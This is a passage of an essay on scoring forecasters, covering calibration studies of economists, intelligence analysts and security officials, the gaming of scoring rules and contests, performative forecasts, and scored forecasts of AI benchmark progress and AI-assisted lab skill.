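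Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared the uncertainty stated in the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with the size of the forecasters' actual errors, according to the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024). The two roughly matched for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes this pattern. An average across all horizons would hide the difference.

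Tetlock's experts also did worst on long-term questions. The economists have less excuse, because they can regularly check their forecasts against official statistics. But someone forecasting two years ahead must wait two years for each result, and one recession may make several of those forecasts wrong. Finance executives were overconfident too, according to a 2013 study by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, though Moore and colleagues list it among studies that collected relatively few judgements at irregular intervals.

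### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes found the opposite error in a Canadian strategic intelligence unit. They collected every forecast in its reports from March 2005 to December 2011 to which an analyst had assigned a probability on a scale from 0 to 10. Subject experts then determined what had happened. The outcome was clear for 1,514 of the forecasts, including one that gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months.

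About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which Murphy's split divides as follows:

0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074.

The analysts' forecasts achieved 76% of the maximum possible discrimination, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. Their remaining miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, by about 7.6 points on average. Events they thought likely happened even more often than they predicted.

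Easy questions might explain some of this success. Analysts chose what to forecast, and they may often have predicted that things would stay as they were. In one example from the reports, they gave a 9 in 10 chance that distrust between a country and a group would keep them from forming a stronger alliance. Mandel himself wrote in Policy Options that it is difficult to be overconfident when one is usually right.

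But easy questions don't explain why the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts, since people usually become overconfident as questions get harder. The analysts were also more cautious on subjects that mattered more to policymakers. Policymakers are more likely to remember a confident forecast that was wrong than a cautious one that was right, and Mandel and Barnes suggest that the profession teaches analysts to be informative while avoiding overstatement.

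Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out many forecasts. About 20% of those with numbers were too vague to settle, and about 16% of all forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. The score worsened to 0.090 when they gave the vague outcomes partial credit, and to 0.097 when they treated the forecasts without numbers as 50%. Both scores are still good, but readers of the reports had to interpret the vague forecasts too.

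Senior analysts in this unit were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, but they were no less underconfident.

Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple conversion could correct for underconfidence in forecasts, such as by treating 75% as 90% and 90% as certain. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and results from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they chose the conversion after seeing the outcomes, and it turns every 90% forecast into a claim of certainty, which a single miss would disprove.

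### National security officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested a much wider group of professionals. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced courses at four defence colleges. In most classes, more than 90% took part. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 answers to more than 250 questions.

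Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

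The errors were larger at the top of the scale (33 points) than at the bottom (22 points), which overconfidence alone would not explain. The officials also tended to believe false statements. This could matter if, for example, an official reads ambiguous signs as proof of a threat.

All nineteen classes were overconfident, as were soldiers and civilians, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans. They were roughly as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys online, and significantly more overconfident than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. Two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

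The 63,130 answers cover only about 250 outcomes, but an error of 33 points is far too large to be due to chance. Friedman acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so the results measure their first impressions. The Canadian forecasts came from written reports, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. Gigerenzer's point about hand-picked questions also applies, because the statements weren't a random sample of the problems officials face at work.

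Other studies of intelligence work give mixed results. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgements in US National Intelligence Estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

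### Comparing the fields

| Forecasters | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political experts | 284 people, about 29,000 predictions | 12 points overconfident |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 2,860 people, 344 questions | 65.4% sure, 63.3% right |
| Weather forecasters | Rain the next day | Well calibrated |
| Economic forecasters | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 53% sure, 23% right |
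| Canadian intelligence analysts | 1,514 forecasts | 7.6 points underconfident |
| National security officials | 1,894 people, more than 250 questions | 90% sure, about 57% right |

The sizes of these errors aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed too much. Some people answered a survey in minutes, while others wrote reports for ministers, and the questions took anywhere from a night to several years to resolve. The experiments in the Good Judgment Project and Friedman's survey compared people within each study, not across fields.

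Scoring found overconfidence in some groups, underconfidence in others and good calibration in others, and the forecasters' standing did not indicate which to expect. Senior officials did about as badly as the public, while volunteers with no special knowledge of the topics were nearly calibrated. Moving every forecast towards 50%, on the assumption that all professionals are overconfident, would have improved the security officials' answers but made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

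### When past scores predict future ones

The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that a forecaster's track record helps predict how accurate their next forecast will be. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants on 199 events, describes their skill as surprisingly consistent over two years. But new forecasters have no record, so an organiser might begin by giving them psychological tests.

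*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used a later IARPA tournament to compare how well test results and each person's record up to a given point predicted accuracy on later questions. Before forecasting, everyone took tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge. The tournament's first season, in 2018, had 326 reasonably active volunteers and 188 questions. The second, in 2019, had 547 paid online workers and 398 questions.

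At first, only the tests were available to predict accuracy, and they helped somewhat. By the time twenty of the tournament's questions had settled, people's records predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did, in both seasons. Early in the first season, though, the most informative part of the record was the number of forecasts a person had made, largely because people who kept revising their forecasts tended to do better. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after about forty questions. Among the paid workers, who all put in similar effort, past accuracy was the most informative part of the record from the start.

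Himmelstein and colleagues also tested their predictions on questions they had set aside. A correlation of 1 would mean they had predicted people's later accuracy perfectly, and 0 would mean they had done no better than chance.

| Evidence used | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological tests | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past record, simple average accuracy | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past record, adjusted for question and timing | 0.41 | 0.55 |

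The adjustment matters because questions get easier as their deadlines approach. Without it, someone who forecasts in the last week will have a better average score than an equally skilled person who forecasts three months earlier. Even with the adjustment, forecasters' records left most of the differences in their later accuracy unexplained.

Giving more weight to people with better records also improved the group's pooled forecast slightly. In the second season, its average Brier score fell from about 0.170 to 0.162 (half the published figures, which use a 0-to-2 scale). In the first season, weighting people by their test results worked almost as well as weighting by their records.

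These findings all concern accuracy on geopolitical questions that stayed open for two or three months on average. Himmelstein and colleagues expect past scores to be even more informative in fields where forecasters have deeper expertise, but they did not test this.

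## Forecasts that scoring handles badly

In the tournaments that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, forecasters all received the same list of questions, most of which were settled within months, and they could not influence the outcomes. Scores are much harder to interpret when any of these conditions is not met.

### Choosing easy questions

A forecaster can improve her average Brier score by answering questions whose outcomes are nearly certain, without learning anything. Even if she knows the true chances exactly, her expected penalty is 0.02 for a 2% event and 0.24 for a 40% event. If her average so far is 0.10, any question with a true chance between about 11% and 89% will, on average, make it worse. She therefore has a reason to skip uncertain questions, which are the ones on which people most need advice.

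The best way to stop forecasters from raising their scores by choosing easy questions is to have someone else choose the questions and have everyone answer all of them. If contestants may skip some, the organiser can fill each gap with the group's median forecast, so that a skipped hard question still counts towards the average. Scoring a forecaster against others who answered the same question also helps, but she can still pick questions on which she thinks the others are wrong. Finding those questions may be useful, but her score then describes her accuracy only on them.

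A common list has a cost too, since it may leave out the subjects a specialist knows best.

### Prizes for first place

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but a contestant may care only about winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her only rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 80%, even though the exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.02.

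Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. A well-calibrated person may therefore look overconfident in a contest. The Good Judgment Project gave the top 2% of its volunteers the title of superforecaster, so ambition may explain some of the volunteers' slight overconfidence. A reader can correct for this by moving the forecasts back towards 50%, but has to guess how much each contestant wanted to win.

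Some contestants plan for this openly. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on American college basketball run by the data-science platform Kaggle. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A clear leader has the opposite incentive, as MacKay did in his football contest. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster who knows that each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she reports honestly, she beats them when the likelier outcome happens in more than 70% of the events. If she hedges to 30% and 70%, that threshold falls to 60%. Hedging worsens her average score by 0.04, but her lead is larger than that.

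Monroe and colleagues prove that this distortion does not fade as the number of questions grows, though many people had assumed that such distortions do. They also show that two rivals will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

An organiser could avoid the problem by paying all forecasters according to their own scores, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the strictly best choice if it picks the winner without any element of chance. They propose a lottery instead. Call 1 minus a forecaster's Brier score her result. With n contestants and one question,

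chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her result − the others' average result).

She can't change the others' results, so she maximises her chance of winning by minimising her own expected Brier score, which she does by reporting what she believes. In the example above, she would estimate her chance of the prize at 50.5% if she reported the 80% she believes, and at 49.4% if she reported 95%.

This lottery encourages honest forecasts, but luck mostly decides the winner. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 300 would have less than a 1% chance. Witkowski and colleagues suggest a second version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster will almost certainly win.

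However, the lotteries need a very large number of questions to identify the better forecaster reliably. If two forecasters' expected scores differ by 0.01, as in MacKay's calculation, an ordinary comparison of their scores would pick the better one 95% of the time after about 270 questions, but the lotteries would need about 27,000. The second version also guarantees honesty only if contestants treat the questions as unrelated, which they wouldn't if several depended on the same election.

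### Rare events

Suppose an engineer says a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and a critic says 1 in 100. The dam then stands for fifty years. That result was about 95% likely if the engineer was right and about 60% likely if the critic was, so it favours the engineer's estimate by only 1.6 to 1.

Combining many low-probability forecasts makes their calibration easier to judge, but each added forecast helps only a little. Suppose an engineer gave a 0.1% chance to each of a thousand independent failures and none happened. Her record would look excellent, but there would be a 5% chance of the same record if the true risk were three times as high.

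A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge very small probabilities. For example, someone whose 20% forecasts come true 20% of the time has not shown that she can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance. IARPA's questions left out very unlikely events, so even the superforecasters' results provide little evidence of how well they judge such risks.

The most practical remedy is to divide the rare event into steps that are common enough to check. Perhaps the dam fails only if there is an extreme flood, a gate jams and the operators don't clear it in time. If each step has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000, and forecasters can check the 10% figures against records from many dams. But small errors multiply, so if each chance is really 20%, the overall risk is eight times as high. The steps may also be linked, for example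 if the storm that causes the flood also cuts the power to the gate.

People often make evaluation harder by checking forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* gives examples of this from newspapers and broadcasters. If only cases in which the event happened are scored, the Brier penalty is always (1 − p)², and the best forecast is always 100%. Someone who predicts a crash every year will look accurate when one comes, so the scoring has to include the years without a crash.

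### The size of the loss

Suppose two towns each have a 5% chance this year of a flood that causes more than $1 million of damage. Such a flood would cost $2 million on average in the first town and $200 million in the second. A forecast of 5% gets the same Brier score in both towns, but the expected loss from such floods is $100,000 in the first and $10 million in the second.

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, argue that most real risks are more like flood damage than yes/no questions, because their size varies. These losses are sensitive to extreme events and to errors in the forecaster's model, while a yes/no question limits the effect of both. The argument applies to most of the forecasts in Tetlock's own studies.

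An organiser can ask about several levels of damage, such as $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, or ask for a full probability distribution and evaluate it with the continuous ranked probability score. Either method helps, but only partly, because the average loss may depend mostly on the worst floods, which have the fewest outcomes to check. A town deciding how much insurance to buy should not treat a good record on yes/no questions as evidence that the forecaster can estimate the largest losses.

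### Testing experts on seed questions

Some forecasts can't be scored in time to be useful, such as how much a melting ice sheet will raise the sea by 2100. The mathematician Roger Cooke described a method for these cases, which he called the classical model, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each expert answers the real questions along with perhaps ten seed questions from the same field, whose answers the examiner already knows or will soon learn.

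For each quantity, the expert gives three figures. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. The figures divide the scale into four parts, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Her accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get results at least as far from those shares as hers.

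Suppose that, for one expert, the true answers to ten seed questions fall in the two middle parts, five in each. Her accuracy score is about 0.55. For a colleague, three true answers fall below his lowest figure, two in each middle part and three above his highest. His score is about 0.002, although six misses in ten is typical of the experts McKenzie and colleagues tested. The examiner multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges were, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the result to weight the expert's answers to the real questions. Even if the colleague's ranges were twice as informative as hers, he would get less than 1% of the weight.

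In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Few of the real questions had been resolved, so they set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. On a measure that combined accuracy and informativeness, the weighted answers beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and the simple average did better on statistical accuracy alone.

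This partly addresses a concern that Robert Clemen raised in 2008, that the weights might fit only the seed questions used to set them. It can't address the main criticism, that seed questions may not resemble the real ones. An expert who knows last year's ice measurements well may have no special ability to foresee 2100. Splitting the seed questions into two groups doesn't test for that, because the answers in both groups are already available or soon will be.

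### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Another approach replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and paying each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median. She could then be paid for forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century without waiting for the century to end. If she expects the other group to do careful research, her best guess about their answer should be close to her best guess about the truth.

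But if everyone expects the others to answer zero, or to give a figure from a quick web search, everyone does best by giving that same answer. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent is enough to rule out these lazy agreements, leaving the diligent answer as the only one on which everyone can agree.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they think the other group doesn't know. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Keeping group membership secret makes it harder for friends to coordinate their answers.

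In a first experiment, 1,284 online participants answered ten questions about figures due at the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third was entered only in a random prize draw. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's.

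On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, those matching the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the real outcomes. This is only weak evidence that they were worse calibrated. The measure added up the squared distances from the truth of all five points in a person's range, so it favoured narrow ranges. Those matching the panel may have scored worse only because they gave wider ranges to express more uncertainty.

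A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes. Neither group would have that incentive on a question that can't be settled.

The second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted US deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under thirteen policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 that year by the end of September. The teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found weak evidence for such orders, though they often examined looser versions.

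The main criticism of reciprocal scoring is that two groups who read the same evidence can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that informed opinion is right. The method can still give forecasters a reason to work hard on a distant question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary scoring for threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow and there are few good substitutes.

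### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast states the chance of an event if something else happens first, such as the chance that traffic deaths will fall if a city adopts a particular plan. This forecast can be scored only if the city adopts the plan. When nobody acts on conditional forecasts, this limit mostly just wastes information, but the problem is more serious when a decision-maker uses them to choose between options.

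Suppose a mayor will adopt whichever of two plans her adviser says is likelier to succeed. He believes plan A has a 50% chance and plan B has a 10% chance. If he reports this honestly, she adopts A, and his expected Brier score is 0.25. If he says 5% for A and 10% for B, she adopts B, and his expected score improves to 0.09. His false forecast for A is never scored because she doesn't adopt A. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) credits Othman and Sandholm with showing in 2010 that proper scoring rules can reward false forecasts when the forecasts influence decisions.

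Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the decision-maker choose partly at random. The mayor might adopt the plan with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. If she divides the adviser's penalty by the probability she had assigned to the plan she adopted, the expected penalty weights both forecasts equally, and he can't gain by steering her choice. But few elected officials would be willing to adopt what looks like the worse plan one time in ten. A forecast for the less likely plan also carries ten times the usual penalty, so luck has a larger effect on the adviser's score.

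Even honest conditional forecasts may not show what a policy does. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the pandemic. A forecaster who thinks governments will impose mandates mainly if deaths are rising will predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives. Asking her to imagine a mandate that starts immediately, with everything else unchanged, isolates the mandate's effect. But nobody can observe the same country both with and without the mandate, so Karger and colleagues turned to reciprocal scoring.

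### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the chance of the event is fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. The assumption fails for a performative forecast, whose publication changes the chance of the event.

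A newspaper might publish a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers might be more likely to withdraw their money if p is high. If publishing p makes the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.6p, an honest forecast must satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.6p, because it has to be correct after people have read it. The only solution is 25%.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
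|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.138 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 0%, even though she knows the chance of a run will then be 10%. Her expected score is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the chance of a run, but q now depends on her published forecast, p. Publishing a false zero adds 0.01 through the first term, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which cuts the second term from 0.1875 to 0.09.

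In this case the false forecast calms depositors. For a weaker bank, where a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.3 + 0.6p, the honest forecast is 75%. But a forecast of 100% gets the best expected score, and it raises the chance of a run to 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem, not just the Brier score. Under any such rule, there are cases where another forecast scores better than the only self-consistent one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100%.

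They also limit how large the error can be. Under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the first bank, the limit is 0.6 × 50, or 30 percentage points, and the actual gap is 10. If the influence were 0.1, the gap could not exceed 5 points.

For yes/no questions, an organiser who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as he likes. But under such a rule, the same small misreport might have to cost an expert millions of dollars near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

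Self-consistency doesn't always determine which forecast to publish, either. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure would each prove correct once published. The Brier score gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected penalty, although depositors would much prefer 10%.

One remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for her influence. In each round, she reports the chance produced by the last published forecast, treating it as fixed. Starting from a forecast of zero, she would forecast 10%, 16%, 19.6% and so on towards 25% for the first bank. This method requires many similar cases or a good model of how readers react. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits and constructs scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

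If nobody needs the forecast immediately, the organiser can keep it sealed until the question settles. That restores the usual reason to forecast honestly, but the sealed figure is the chance of a bank run if no newspaper prints a forecast, and printing it may make it wrong.

### Forecasters who control the outcome

A forecaster may also be able to bring about the event herself. A contractor who gives a 90% chance that a bridge will open by the end of the year will get a Brier score of 0.01 if it opens and 0.81 if it doesn't. She can hire more workers in December, or open one lane and call the bridge finished. If she had said 10%, she would have had the same incentive to delay. In general, making the outcome she forecast as likelier happen improves her score by twice the distance between her forecast and 50%.

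Unlike the physician who spread typhoid, she knows that she is making her own forecasts come true, and this may be harmless. A long record of bridges that opened on time is good evidence that she keeps her promises, which is what a bus company planning new routes wants to know. But it is weak evidence of how well she predicts things she can't control, such as how many people will use the bridge.

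The best safeguards are a definition of "open" written in advance, someone other than the contractor to decide whether the bridge meets it, and a separate record for outcomes within her control. Outsiders' forecasts of the same date would help show how much her inside knowledge adds. A company that forecasts its own launch dates is in the same position as the contractor.

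## Scored forecasts of AI progress

People outside the AI companies can't make their forecasts of AI progress come true by building the systems themselves, so their records are a better test of foresight than the companies' records. Many of these forecasts are about benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. A benchmark gives a numerical result within a year or two, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a system is useful for real work.

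### Benchmarks that fell early

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, but the best system reached 50.3%.

In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) admits that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress. He therefore published his own forecasts in July 2022, giving a probability distribution for each benchmark score a year later. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, he had given a 66% chance to a score below the actual result. Both results were well within the range he expected.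 Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

His readers disagreed about one of the settlement rules. A version of GPT-4 that could run code later reached 84.3% on MATH, and one reader asked why that shouldn't count. Another replied that rules from early 2022 excluded calculators, because a program can try a thousand possible answers.

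The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. Both groups had given low probabilities to what happened in AI:

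| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%. According to Steinhardt, one reason their forecasts were low is that they had failed to anticipate Minerva, a system that raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the time they were answering. The experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

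### Four misses with one cause

If the four outcomes in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Both groups would then look badly miscalibrated.

But the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and a better model tends to do better at mathematics, exams and reading. If one development brings about all four results, the chance of getting them all can be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The actual chance lies between that maximum and the figure for independent outcomes. By the survey statisticians' formula, four questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent ones.

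The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but their four misses are closer to one bad miss than to four independent ones. Forecasts from another period, when progress might be slower than expected, would be a more useful check than forecasts on more benchmarks from the same period.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters did better in a survey by AI Digest, which asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The respondents expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

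Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the survey results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, so the survey focused on skills needed for AI research.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
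| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a system starts from and 1 is a baseline set by human experts.

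Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters expected the SWE-Bench Verified score to rise by about 16 points, and many reasoned that companies were working hard to raise it, but it rose by 9. On Cybench, some expected companies to withhold high scores, since a system good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what their systems could do.

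The FrontierMath median was less impressive than it looks, because combining earlier and later forecasts cancelled much of their error. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

A one-year horizon may have made these questions easier than those in the 2022 tournament, but forecasters can also miss badly over a few months. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular survey panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About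 the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Later problem sets may prove harder, but the institute says that the 2026 question will settle at 33% or more.

The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks comes from a set of only fifteen problems, as one reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would mean about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one AI system by only two. The experts' median forecast was too low under the question's rules, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence of how badly they misjudged AI in general.

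In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can complete 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with over seven months of the year left.

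### Money, risk levels and public concern

The AI Digest survey also asked about AI's effects in the world, with more mixed results. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed growth that was at most about threefold, which would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Revenue grew almost fivefold from Epoch AI's figure.

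Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected the share to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. Anyone who concluded from the revenue question that forecasters underestimate everything about AI would have raised this forecast and made it less accurate.

Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but a score from three questions is almost no evidence of poor calibration. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would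 have been a 12% chance of all three levels rising. A fourth question, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework.

### Opposite errors in biology

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants thought AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

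This mattered because other forecasts depended on it. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. By their own figures, many experts should have become much more worried once that happened. But when the institute asked 77 people a similar question later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but it does show that a conditional forecast may be a poor guide to what people will believe once the condition is met.

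Those 77 people were also forecasting the results of an experiment, and this time most of them expected too much of AI. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared the results with the forecasts:

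| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from AI. But if 27% of people with AI could complete the tasks, a result as low as 5.2% would be extremely unlikely.

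The two biology results are compatible because the virology test measured the quality of written answers, while the trial required beginners to keep cells alive and put DNA into them. AI gave expert answers sooner than people expected but helped novices with lab work less than they expected.

### Wrong medians and narrow ranges

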